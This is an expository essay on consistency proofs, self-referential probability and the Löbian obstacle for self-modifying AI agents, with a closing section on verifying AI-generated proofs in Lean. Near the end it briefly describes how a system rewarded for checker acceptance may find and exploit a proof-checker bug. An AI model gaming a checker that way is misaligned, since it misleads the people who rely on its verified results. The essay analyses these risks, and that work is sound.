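Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that logicians chose the wrong sentence to express the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA). They chose Con(PA), the single sentence "no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction." Artemov instead uses a series of statements, one for each number n, of the form "n does not encode a PA proof of a contradiction." If PA is consistent, it proves every statement in the series by calculation, so adding the whole series as axioms changes nothing, while adding Con(PA) gives a stronger theory.

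Artemov uses nonstandard models to explain the difference. These structures satisfy all the axioms of PA but contain extra elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of them Con(PA) is false, because an extra element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". Such an element is not an ordinary number and does not code any proof that someone could write down. He concludes that "for every x" in Con(PA) covers objects that have nothing to do with consistency.

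The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on how one reads the language of PA. Mathematicians normally take "for every x" in arithmetic to mean every ordinary number. On this reading, Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent. The extra elements of nonstandard models help explain why PA cannot prove Con(PA), but they don't change what the sentence means. They also affect every other general statement of arithmetic. Fermat's last theorem, written in the language of PA, covers them too, yet nobody thinks it therefore goes beyond what Fermat claimed.

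Artemov's own formal argument shows how hard it is to separate the series from Con(PA). To prove within PA that consistency is equivalent to the series, he has to express "every statement in the series holds" as a single sentence in the language of PA, and PA proves that sentence equivalent to Con(PA). The series is weaker than Con(PA) only while its statements are kept separate.

### A selector that works for inconsistent theories

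A much simpler program also meets the formal definition. Given n, it checks whether n codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the check as a PA proof of "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If so, it copies the proof of 0 = 1 and adds the same statement as the last line, since everything follows from a contradiction. PA easily proves that this program always succeeds.

This is no reason to believe that PA is consistent, because the same trick works for any theory with enough arithmetic, consistent or not. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), posted to a mailing list for logicians, Richard Kimberly Heck had made a closely related point. Heck considered the claim that, for each n, a theory proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Even a weak part of PA can prove this claim about PA with "0 = 1" added as an axiom. Artemov replied that the analysis was correct but that this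 was not his proposal. In *Forward: Provability of Consistency* (2019), Chow had already said on the same list that he thought this kind of result had long been known. Yong Cheng's survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) is more favourable and credits Artemov with vindicating Hilbert's programme "to some extent".

Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows exactly how weak the formal definition is. Suppose a program can check, for each number, whether it has property F. Then PA has a selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when PA proves "if Con(PA), then every number has F". For the consistency of PA, this is the tautology "if Con(PA), then Con(PA)".

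The same result explains why PA has no selector proof that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent, a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found independently in 2019. If it had one, PA would prove "if PA is consistent, so is PA plus Con(PA)". PA plus Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The definition therefore excludes some true consistency claims but not the trick.

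Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, excludes the trick by adding an informal condition. The selector must come from a meaningful proof that the given derivation does not end in a contradiction. The formal verification only shows that this proof uses no assumptions from outside PA. He answers the complaint that this makes the result depend on informal judgement by saying that the usual view depends on it too. PA proves that 0 = 1 is unprovable in Rosser's sense, and logicians have to judge that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's version does not.

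That reply is fair, but the judgements are different. Once logicians have agreed that Con(PA) is the right way to express PA's consistency, any correct proof of it is acceptable. Artemov has to accept one selector proof and reject another, although both prove the same series. So the informal argument has to provide the reason for believing that PA is consistent.

Anyone who doubts PA can doubt this argument too. If d did code a proof of 0 = 1, Artemov's selector would use the axioms in that proof to show that all its lines are true, and would still produce a PA proof that d does not code a proof of 0 = 1. The method also gives a selector proof of consistency for PA plus the negation of Con(PA), a theory that also proves its own inconsistency.

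Artemov accepts that the value of such a proof depends on how far one already trusts the theory. He thinks the proof benefits someone who does trust it, because she no longer has to adopt new principles to establish the theory's consistency, and then further principles to establish theirs. The argument may well be useful to her, since it derives the consistency claim for each proof from axioms she accepts. But Hilbert wanted to justify strong theories by weaker and safer ones, and Artemov grants that proving the consistency of ZF in PA remains out of reach.

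### Which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem excludes

In 2019 the logician Lev Beklemishev asked Artemov which consistency proofs Gödel's second theorem rules out. Artemov now answers with another result of Gadsby's. A selector proof is compact if PA proves that all the selector's outputs use axioms from one fixed finite list. PA proves uniform reflection for any finite part of itself, so it can combine the separate results of a compact proof into one general statement. A compact selector proof of consistency would therefore give a PA proof of Con(PA), which the second theorem rules out. Conversely, any general statement that PA proves has a compact selector proof of all its instances.

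Artemov says non-compact proofs may need an unlimited supply of axioms. His selector uses truth definitions and induction axioms of increasing complexity. But the formal definition depends on what PA can prove about the outputs. If PA is consistent, the trick selector writes out only simple calculations, which need very few axioms. It is still non-compact, because PA cannot rule out that some n codes a contradiction and makes the program copy a proof with other axioms. So non-compactness does not distinguish Artemov's proof from the trick either.

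### Lucas, Penrose and Löb's theorem

Artemov concludes that his work dismantles the Lucas–Penrose argument, because a machine can verify its own consistency. But Lucas needs only one arithmetical sentence that a person can establish and the machine cannot, whether or not that sentence is the best way to express consistency. A machine that prints the theorems of PA never prints Con(PA), with or without selector proofs, and a person who trusts PA's axioms can still infer it.

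Lucas's real difficulty was knowing whether the mechanist's machine is consistent, and selector proofs don't help him with that. Every formal theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, even an inconsistent one, has a selector proof of its own consistency. He would have to trust the machine's axioms before such a proof could reassure him.

Löb's theorem still holds, and as Grobner notes, selector proofs do not provide a general way to pass from "PA proves S" to S. PA can prove that every instance of explicit reflection is provable, so a mathematician who reasons in PA can know in advance that PA will justify the step from any particular proof to its conclusion. But she still cannot prove in PA that she will never come across a correct proof of 0 = 1. Selector proofs also do not help the mathematician whose colleague's proof is lost, because explicit reflection requires the number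 that codes the proof, which she does not have.

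## Trusting one's own reasoning to a degree

A mathematician who can't prove that PA is consistent can still think it extremely unlikely that PA proves 0 = 1. She can also think that nearly everything she proves is true without claiming that all of it is. Chalmers's argument allows for this, because the contradiction he derives arises only for someone who is certain of her own consistency. Replacing certainty with probability removes some of the difficulties of trusting one's own reasoning, but sentences about one's own probabilities create new ones.

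### The preface paradox

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. In the preface she still apologises for the mistakes that remain, because long books nearly always contain some. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* also covers the lottery paradox, which has a similar structure. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, although one will win.

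Suppose the book makes 500 independent claims and the author is 99.9 per cent sure of each. The probability that all are true is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent, so there is a 39 per cent chance of at least one mistake. With 693 claims a mistake is more likely than not, and with 5,000 the chance of a flawless book is below 1 per cent. These probabilities are consistent. The paradox appears only if we treat "very probable" as "believed" and assume that anyone who believes each claim must also believe that the whole book is true.

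If PA proves each of 500 statements, it also proves that all 500 hold. It can't prove a statement with 99.9 per cent certainty, so it can't treat itself as probably sound. A person, however, may be less sure that all 500 statements hold than she is of each one. If believing a statement means being at least 99.9 per cent sure of it, she can believe A and "if A, then B" without believing B, because she may be only 99.8 per cent sure of B. She then fails Smullyan's closure condition, so Löb's argument doesn't apply to her.

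The author's figures depend on her mistakes being independent, like slips in separate proofs, but a doubt about the axioms affects every theorem at once. Suppose a mathematician makes no slips and her only worry is a 0.1 per cent chance that PA is unsound. Then the probability that all her theorems are true is at least 99.9 per cent, however many she proves. This idealised mathematician can therefore be highly confident in whatever she proves in PA, but a real one who has published hundreds of proofs should expect to have made a slip somewhere.

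### Deferring to one's later opinion

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle of self-trust for degrees of confidence, or credences, in his 1984 paper "Belief and the Will". He called it Reflection:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

A person should have credence r in A now, on the supposition that she will later have credence r in A. Her present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose a mathematician will hear tomorrow whether a lemma is correct, and thinks the chances are even. If it is correct, she will be 90 per cent sure of her theorem, and otherwise 30 per cent. She should then be 60 per cent sure today. If she were 80 per cent sure, she would be expecting to lose confidence without adjusting for it.

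The principle has well-known exceptions. A man may expect that after an evening of heavy drinking he will feel sure he can drive home safely, but this gives him no reason to believe it now. A woman who remembers today's lunch knows that in a year she will be unsure what she ate, but she shouldn't be unsure now. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to his critics that most of their examples resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement.

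Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads the original principle as covering only learning and other favourable changes of opinion, not changes caused by drink or forgetting. This restriction is sensible, but it means a person must have some view about whether her later reasoning will be good before she can defer to it.

In standard probability theory, credences change only with new evidence, not with further thought. *Logical Induction* illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the theory requires a perfect reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can't meet this requirement, but that doesn't make her unreasonable. A theory of mathematical confidence has to let her credence change as she thinks.

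### A sentence about one's own confidence

Suppose a woman's credences obey the laws of probability, and she is always certain what they are. Let B be a sentence she knows to be equivalent to "my credence in B is below one half".

- If her credence in B is at least one half, she is certain that it is. She is therefore certain that B is false, so her credence in B is 0.
- If her credence in B is below one half, she is certain of that too. She is therefore certain that B is true, so her credence in B is 1.

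Neither case is possible. So nobody who understands such sentences can both obey the laws of probability and know all her credences exactly.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) contains a similar result about certainty alone. It starts from a theory with some basic laws of probability and a rule that gives every theorem probability 1. The theory becomes inconsistent if one adds the principle "if A is certain, then it is certain that A is certain". The proof uses a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not certain" and closely follows Chalmers's derivation. The result does not rule out that a reasoner is certain of all her certainties, as long as this principle is not itself one of the theorems to which the rule applies.

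The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that rational credences sometimes have to break the laws of probability. In one of his arguments, which concerns accuracy, a person gets a penalty for each credence equal to the square of its distance from the truth, where a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If her credences in B and "not B" add up to 1, as the laws require, she does best with credence one half in each. B is then false, and her total penalty is ¼ + ¼ = ½. But if she has credence one half in B and 1 in "not B", B is still false and her total penalty is only ¼.

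One reply is that this way of scoring rewards her for making B false rather than for responding well to her evidence. The recommended credences are also unstable, because someone who is certain of "not B" has every reason to lower her credence in B to 0, which would make B true.

It seems better to give up exact self-knowledge. Philosophers have defended such self-knowledge by arguing that people who don't know their own credences will accept bets that are sure to lose money. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even gross ignorance of one's own beliefs need not lead to such bets. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, proposes instead that a rational person should suspend judgement about sentences like B. But someone who suspends judgement about B has no credence in it at all, and therefore none below one half, so she seems able to work out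 that B is false. Bowen's proposal needs some way to block that inference.

Another option, proposed in *How to express self-referential probability*, is to restate the principle of self-knowledge with a truth predicate, roughly as "if it is true that my credence in A is at least 70 per cent, then I am certain that it is". This builds on Kripke's theory of truth, in which some paradoxical sentences are neither true nor false, so the principle need not apply to them.

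### Knowing one's probabilities almost exactly

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that self-knowledge needs to be only very slightly inexact. The result came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, which announced it in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

They start with a consistent theory and add a symbol P for the reasoner's own probabilities. A probability assignment is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and gives every logical truth probability 1. They prove that there is a coherent assignment for the whole enlarged language which gives the theory's axioms probability 1 and has the following property for every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

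If the probability of A is strictly between a and b, then the sentence "P(A) is strictly between a and b" has probability 1.

The reasoner therefore knows each of its probabilities to within a millionth, or any smaller margin, but not always exactly.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If the reasoner's probability for this sentence were below 30 per cent, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore certain that the sentence was true. If the probability were above 30 per cent, the reasoner would be certain that the sentence was false. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 30 per cent. The reasoner is certain that this probability lies between 29.99 and 30.01 per cent, but considers it only 30 per cent likely to be below 30 per cent.

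To prove that such an assignment exists, we take any coherent assignment and list all the true statements that place one of its probabilities strictly between two fractions. Many coherent assignments give probability 1 to every statement on this list. A fixed-point theorem then shows that at least one assignment gives probability 1 to every statement on its own list.

This reasoner can't be certain that it has the property in general. If it were certain of that, and also that its probabilities are coherent, it could follow the argument about the 30 per cent sentence and conclude that its probability for the sentence is exactly 30 per cent. It would then be certain that the sentence is false while giving it a probability of 30 per cent. As with factivity in the knower paradox, the problem comes from being certain of a principle about oneself, even when the principle is true.

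The proof also gives no way to calculate the probabilities. A result by Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, implies that there is none if the theory includes PA. They show that no program can compute a probability function that gives every theorem of PA probability 1 and adds the probabilities of any two sentences that PA proves incompatible. The proof is roughly as follows:

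1. Suppose that a program can compute such probabilities to any desired precision.
2. Go through all the sentences of arithmetic in turn. For each, keep either the sentence or its negation, so that everything kept so far has a positive probability of being true together. At least one choice always works, and a program can find one, because it needs only to calculate precisely enough to see that the probability is above 0.
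3. The sentences kept are consistent, include every theorem of PA, and settle every question of arithmetic.
4. A program could therefore list a complete and consistent theory that contains PA. Gödel's first theorem rules this out.

The best one can have is a program whose guesses eventually approach the right probability. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless for finite beings, because one can never tell how close the current guess is. They suggest a weaker requirement, for example only that someone who has learnt A and "if A, then B" be certain of B.

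### A reasoner that comes to trust its later self

The algorithm in *Logical Induction*, which learns to expect no proof of a contradiction in PA up to any given length, avoids this restriction because its probabilities become coherent only in the limit. On any particular day, they may conflict with one another or with theorems it has not yet seen.

The algorithm's probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. Each day a slow theorem prover proves more theorems, and the algorithm sets new prices so that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the algorithm kept overpricing some easily recognised class of sentences, a trader could profit by selling shares in them. The prices therefore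 come to reflect patterns in mathematics and in the prices themselves.

The self-trust theorem concerns a sequence of sentences, one for each day, and a later day for each of them, both of which must be easy to compute. Roughly, for each sentence S and probability p,

P_today(S | P_later(S) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, up to an error that shrinks to zero as the days go by". If the left-hand side stayed well below p, a trader could buy a cheap bet on S that counted only if the price of S later rose above p, and could then sell S at the higher price. This is close to van Fraassen's principle, but it covers changes of opinion that come from thinking longer. The usual exceptions don't arise because the later prices come from the same procedure with more time and more theorems.

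The algorithm should not always defer to its later self about self-referential sentences. Let S be equivalent to "my probability for S on that later day will be below one half". If the later probability is one half or more, S is false. The exact theorem avoids this problem by blurring the condition "above p", so that probabilities very near p only partly satisfy it. The algorithm then defers to its later opinions in general, but can still treat S as false if the later probability is exactly one half.

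The algorithm can also handle sentences about its own current probabilities. For example, one series has a sentence for each day that is equivalent to "the algorithm's probability for this sentence today is below 80 per cent". The algorithm's probabilities for these sentences approach 80 per cent, so closely that no fast trader can predict whether they will be above or below it.

However, the theorem guarantees nothing about any single sentence or any particular day. The known bounds on how soon the errors become small are poor, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

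### Human confidence in deep mathematical claims

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper about the same algorithm, says that humans seem to trust their own reasoning relatively well most of the time. This is plausible for everyday sums, where a mistake soon causes trouble. A person is well calibrated if about nine in ten of the claims she considers 90 per cent likely turn out to be true, and she can learn this only if she finds out the answers. Similarly, one of the algorithm's guarantees of unbiased estimates requires that it can later compute the correct values.

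Deep mathematical claims provide little of this feedback. *Logical Induction* gives the example of Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. The paper describes a temptation to become more confident that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly two, but no way to say how much more confident. We have even less evidence to calibrate confidence in the consistency of ZFC, because the few systems that turned out to be inconsistent don't yield an error rate.

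People also differ from the algorithm in what they trust. The algorithm's probability for the general statement Con(PA) settles strictly between 0 and 1, because PA's theorems don't rule out the nonstandard models in which Con(PA) is false. Most mathematicians are far more confident of Con(PA) than this result requires, because they take the natural numbers to be just 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Mercier and colleagues examine a rule that captures this way of thinking. Under the rule, the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number up to n has it. Anyone who combined this rule with the laws of probability and the theorems of PA would have to give every truth of arithmetic probability 1, and the language of arithmetic could not define their probabilities. Real mathematicians are not in that position, since they apply the rule to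 Con(PA) because they think they understand the numbers but remain unsure about many other statements that it would settle.

A mathematician who says she is 99.9 per cent sure that ZFC is consistent may well be reasonable, but the figure is hard to test. Finding a contradiction in ZFC would show that she was wrong, but not that 99.9 per cent was too high given what she knew. If ZFC is consistent, no search for contradictions can confirm it.

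## What human self-trust shows about machines

A mathematician can rely on Peano arithmetic (PA) all her life without a proof that it is sound. Researchers at MIRI worried that machines designed to act only on proofs could not do the same. Critics answered that people are a kind of machine and trust their own reasoning, so some machines can. Lucas had also started from the observation that people trust their own reasoning, but he held that machines can't and concluded that people are not machines.

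### An agent that acts only on proofs

markovial and Bagiński, in *Tiling Agents*, use the word "tiling" for an agent that creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which creates another in turn, and so on. In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview, the researcher Benja Fallenstein explains why MIRI cared about such agents. An AI as good as people at AI research might improve itself again and again, and its goals would have to survive every rewrite.

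Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the difficulty in a 2013 draft paper, which MIRI announced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Their agent reasons in a theory T. It takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe, meaning that the action either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing important. Now the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It would like to reason:

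1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe, and I may build it.

The agent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's program, but line 2 is reflection for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 for a particular action only if it already proves that the action is safe. The agent doesn't know in advance which actions its successor will choose, so it needs line 2 for every action the successor might choose. If T is consistent, the agent can't prove this and never approves the successor, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

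The post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the problem to a game in which a program answers whether it wants chocolate and whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. A program wins if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes, every successor they accept says yes, and so on. Programs may consult an oracle that reports whether PA can prove a given statement.

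Let X be the program that says yes to chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when PA proves that the successor is a winner. If PA is sound, X is a winner. Yet X will not accept a copy of itself. To see why, let Z be a program that always refuses chocolate. PA can prove that X, if it is a winner, does not accept Z. So if PA proved that X is a winner, it would also prove that X rejects Z, and therefore that PA has no proof of "Z is a winner". A theory is consistent if there is any sentence it does not prove, so PA would have proved its own consistency.

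Other programs win more easily. One accepts chocolate and rejects every successor, which rules out all improvement. Another accepts a successor only if it has exactly the same code, so it would reject one that did the same things slightly faster.

An agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. For example, an agent that reasons in ZFC can prove PA sound, so it can approve a successor that acts only on proofs in PA. But that successor can approve only something weaker than itself. Starting from a theory strengthened by many rounds of reflection doesn't let the chain continue forever, because each successor would have to use an earlier stage, and the stages are numbered by ordinals, which can't decrease forever.

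Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways round the obstacle. In one, agent number n trusts agent n + 1 provided that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. This condition holds for every n if ZF is consistent, so the trust never runs out, but the agents' theory proves that ZF is inconsistent. In the other, each agent trusts its successor for some unspecified number of further steps, and the number drops by one each time. Neither seems a sensible set of beliefs for a real agent, but they show that even an agent that demands proof can get round the obstacle.

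### The argument from human example

The critics' argument goes roughly like this:

1. People trust their own reasoning.
2. People are physical systems, and a computer could in principle reason as they do.
3. So some computable reasoner trusts its own reasoning.
4. So the Löbian obstacle is not a fundamental limit on machines.

If trusting one's reasoning means proving it sound, line 1 is false, because nobody has proved that all of their own reasoning is sound. Mathematicians have proved that PA is sound using ideas about truth that go beyond PA, but a machine working in ZFC can do this too. So no one is known to have done what MIRI's agent can't do.

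Line 1 is more plausible if trust means belief. Most people think their reasoning is fairly reliable, and some mathematicians think everything they prove is true. If people are computable, then a computable reasoner can have such beliefs. Carlson's machines show this without assuming anything about people, since each of them knows that whatever it knows is true. But their self-trust is safe because they don't know their own programs. An agent that intends to rewrite itself has to read its program, so it loses that protection.

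People may also avoid trouble because they are not quite certain of themselves, or because, unlike Smullyan's patient, they don't work out all the consequences of their beliefs about their own beliefs. Neither explanation is very reassuring to someone designing a careful reasoner.

If trust only means acting on one's own conclusions, line 1 is plainly true, since everyone does that. It is then also true of a pocket calculator, which uses one result to compute the next. MIRI's agent acts on its own proofs too, but it can't approve in advance actions based on proofs it has not seen. Its designers could program it to accept exact copies of itself without proof. That would work if T is sound, but it would not give the agent a way to judge a successor better than itself.

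Line 1 is true of belief and action, but an agent that demands proof needs more than either before it can approve an equally strong successor. Humans show that a reasoner can do without such proofs, which is a reason to question whether designers should demand them.

Line 2 is controversial for a different reason. Penrose thinks the brain is physical but depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. If he were right, or if Lucas were right that the mind is not a machine, line 3 would not follow, and we could learn nothing about computable machines from human self-trust. Their arguments from Gödel's theorem don't establish either view. Even if the mind were not computable, that wouldn't explain how people manage to trust themselves, since McCullough's theory, which no program can generate, can't prove its own consistency either.

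### The online debates

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice. He argued that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well, and that it was unclear why machines should find this harder. Computer scientists also routinely prove facts about programs, even though no general method can decide such facts for every program. An AI could choose changes that are easy to reason about, and require a proof that each one is safe.

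Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work had started from this proposal. Steinhardt expected the resulting agent to be safe because he assumed that a change with a proof of safety is safe. That assumption is line 2 of the agent's own reasoning, and the agent can't prove it. The obstacle appears when an agent tries to use the argument that convinced its designer, and it has nothing to do with the programs that no method can decide.

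Fallenstein thought the agent would need an argument of this general kind. The builder of the first machine in a long series can't examine the millionth, which a far more capable machine will design using principles the builder doesn't know. The builder can only argue that each machine in the series approves safe successors. The first machine can't examine the millionth either, so it needs the same argument.

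Other critics pointed out that evolution and culture had, without any deep mathematics, produced people who can change their own habits of thought. AI developers might similarly arrive at machines that avoid the obstacle without studying it. That is possible, but evolution did not preserve anyone's values. Many people from earlier centuries would be horrified by what their descendants believe.

Paul Christiano accepted much of the human example when he defended the research. People do seem to reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs are accurate, and at the time nobody had a formal account of how a reasoner could do this. If human reasoning has a natural formal description, the example shows that there is something left to discover, though it doesn't provide the description.

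To locate the disagreement, Fallenstein proposed imagining a computer that runs an accurate emulation of Steinhardt's brain. The emulation tries to become far more intelligent while keeping its values. It makes billions of mostly small changes to itself, using careful but ordinary human reasoning to decide which are safe. Fallenstein expected it either to end up with very different values or to realise that it couldn't be confident enough and stop. Fallenstein would have considered the obstacle less important if given a convincing case that the emulation would succeed.

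Steinhardt agreed, with some hedging, to a modest statement of his view: human reasoning makes it likely that there is another kind of reasoning, closer to ours than to formal proof, that Löb's theorem doesn't affect and that is safe enough for a machine that rewrites itself. He did not claim that the emulation would succeed. People are some evidence that reasoning of this kind can avoid the theorem, but not that it is safe enough, because nobody has tried to rewrite their own mind a billion times.

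The emulation would also know its own program, which no person does. If it knew with the certainty of proof both that this was its program and that everything it knew was true, Reinhardt's contradiction would follow. In practice it could avoid the contradiction because, much like Benacerraf with the engineer's sealed box, it would have only empirical evidence that the emulation was accurate. But it would have to rely on that evidence when it judged its own changes.

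### An unproved belief in one's own soundness

The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* gives a more philosophical version of the human example, arguing that every agent, human or artificial, must believe that its reasoning is sound, though none can prove this from first principles. A chess program whose rules omit castling may reason correctly from those rules and still be wrong about the game. Whether its conclusions are true depends on how its symbols relate to the world, which its logic alone can't determine.

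According to the post, the obstacle disappears if an agent can hold this belief outside its logic. The agent expects its own proofs to have true conclusions, so it can expect the same of anyone else's proofs in the same logic. It can therefore let a faster machine find the proofs.

A commenter replied that this only moves the problem. If the agent's original logic is L, its new logic, L′, is L plus the belief that L is sound. The agent now trusts reasoners that use L, but it uses L′ itself, so it does not yet trust a reasoner like itself. The author answered that the agent doesn't need to care what its helper believes, as long as the helper produces valid proofs in L.

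This is correct for a helper that only supplies proofs, but the original agent had no difficulty with such a helper. It can check each finished proof and accept the conclusion by explicit reflection, without any general belief about L. The difficulty arises when it gives the helper authority to act on proofs that the original agent will never see. A belief outside L doesn't allow the original agent to give that authority if it may still act only on what it can prove in L. If the designers let it act on that belief too, they have changed its rule for acting, and it is this change that removes the obstacle.

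The author suggests that an agent should begin with less than complete confidence in its reasoning, test it against experience and revise it when it fails. People do this, and it works well when mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. It works less well when an agent modifies its own mind, because the change may damage the agent's ability to notice mistakes.

### Keeping one's goals through a billion changes

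In the interview with MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser asks Fallenstein about John Doe, who isn't a logical system but feels that he could change himself many times and keep his goals, given enough time to think about each change. Fallenstein replies that John is fairly likely to be wrong. Nothing people do with present technology alters the basic design of their brains, even though they imagine that they modify themselves all the time. The changes they do make are tiny even compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, and a self-improving AI might change itself much more than that.

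Muehlhauser adds that people's goals do change. His own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism changed how he weighed evidence, but his brain kept learning from rewards in the same way. Fallenstein notes that even large changes of opinion stay within a narrow range. People become or stop being environmentalists, but nobody comes to feel a moral duty to make all tools triangular. A change to the underlying design might produce goals that strange.

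The problem gets worse as changes accumulate, because small independent risks add up, as they do over the many claims in a long book. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion changes, the agent must keep the risk per change to about one in 100 billion. No human judgement about a complicated matter has been shown to be that reliable.

Steinhardt suggested relaxing this requirement by using a statistical process whose failures tend to happen together, so that the total risk need not grow with every step. A mathematician who makes no slips is in this position if her only worry is that her axioms are unsound. Fallenstein accepted that the method allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but thought the agent would still have to be extremely confident at most of them. It couldn't get this confidence from experiments, because a small early version can't test how it will behave when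 it is vastly more capable. The only way Fallenstein knew to get it was to have a computer check a formal proof. If John Doe succeeded, he would probably also be relying on computer-checked proofs.

This claim seems too strong. A formal proof can establish how a program would run on ideal hardware, but whether the outcome is good depends on facts about the world. Fallenstein acknowledges this and expects a practical AI to combine proofs about its code with probabilities for everything else. The agent can then be no more confident overall than it is in the probabilistic part.

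Degrees of belief might also reduce the need to appeal to human beings. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. These results and logical induction, which comes to defer to its own later opinions, are better evidence about computable self-trust than human behaviour is, because one can state exactly what the reasoner is and what it trusts.

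### Mathematics by systems that nobody has proved sound

AI systems are now an example that avoids the dispute about whether human minds are computable, because they are certainly programs. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude produced the second proof that Quine's set theory NF is consistent. Nobody has proved that either system reasons soundly, and their designers did not first have to overcome the Löbian obstacle.

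In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* led many readers, himself included, to expect that self-reference would explain much of intelligence. Penrose drew the opposite conclusion about AI but gave self-reference the same importance. Yet nobody had to build anything about self-reference into today's large language models, which Aaronson considers better than most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks. They can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people can, as a by-product of learning to discuss everything else.

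A commenter objected that other models supervise a model's training, which is at least a limited kind of self-reference. A follower of Hofstadter might say that self-reference emerges inside the models without anyone designing it. Aaronson doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up with Hofstadter's book would find this a useful way to think about the models.

A system can be subject to Gödel's and Löb's theorems even if self-reference is not built into it. PA has no built-in vocabulary for proofs, but Gödel showed that it can express statements about its own proofs. Aaronson makes a similar observation about ZFC and computers, which can handle descriptions of themselves simply because they are general enough. A language model, like a person, probably fails Smullyan's closure condition, since it makes mistakes and misses consequences. But an agent built using a language model would face the obstacle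 if it acted only on proofs in a fixed theory.

The success of these models counts against Penrose's broader view that mathematical understanding needs physics no computer can imitate, which Aaronson thinks is wrong. It doesn't strictly refute that view, because Penrose's argument concerns everything people could ever establish, and no list of solved problems covers that. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem still holds, so a system that never gives a false answer must leave open some questions that people who trust it can settle.

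### What a proof checker makes unnecessary

Mathematicians can accept a formal proof without trusting the system that found it. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but a program can check a finished formal proof just by verifying that each step follows the rules. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. As long as the kernel works correctly, it will reject any invalid proof an AI produces.

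This is the practical counterpart of explicit reflection. The mathematician need not accept that everything the AI outputs is true, and it would make no difference if the output were a guess.

She does have to trust some other things, such as the kernel, which may contain a bug like the one that Ramana Kumar used, with help from AI, to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture. That took a contrived proof, but if developers train a system by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts a proof, the system may find such a bug without being told to look. It is therefore worth running an important proof through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share the same bug.

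A checker also can't verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone had written the axioms of NF incorrectly, Lean could still accept a valid proof about the wrong theory. People have to read the definitions to check this, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

People who use Lean to check an AI's proofs also have to trust Lean's logic. That logic can prove ZFC consistent, so if Lean's logic is consistent, no proof in ZFC can show that it is. Confidence in it has to come from the kinds of reasons mathematicians have for trusting set theory. Checking proofs by computer removes the need to trust the AI's reasoning, but people must still trust some reasoning without a proof that it is sound.

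### Why success in mathematics is weak evidence of safe self-modification

A system that searches for proofs can fail a million times with little harm, because the checker discards the failures and mathematicians see only the proof that passes. Its record of solved problems is therefore evidence of how often it finds a valid proof, but says very little about how often it goes wrong. Even one serious failure is too many for an agent that rewrites itself, because the faulty version will choose the next changes.

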